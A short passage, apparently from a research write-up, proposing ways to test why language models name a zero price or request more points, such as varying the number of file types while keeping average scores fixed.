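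A model that names a price of zero in the third row and then switches to a new tool has missed a possibility without suspecting that it had, as Cara did. The zero alone wouldn't show this, because a model that expected any new tools to be worse would also name zero.

Finally, a model may ask for more points because a complete plan is long or hard to work out. Zhang noticed that models tended to write less before reading a harmful record than before avoiding one, so limited reasoning might also distort the number of points they ask for here. Researchers could divide the files into 2, 8 or 32 types while keeping the average scores the same. If the number of points requested rises with the number of types even when all the tools are familiar, the extra points compensate for planning. Another program could then write out the full plan from rules the model has already stated, without adding any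 cases.
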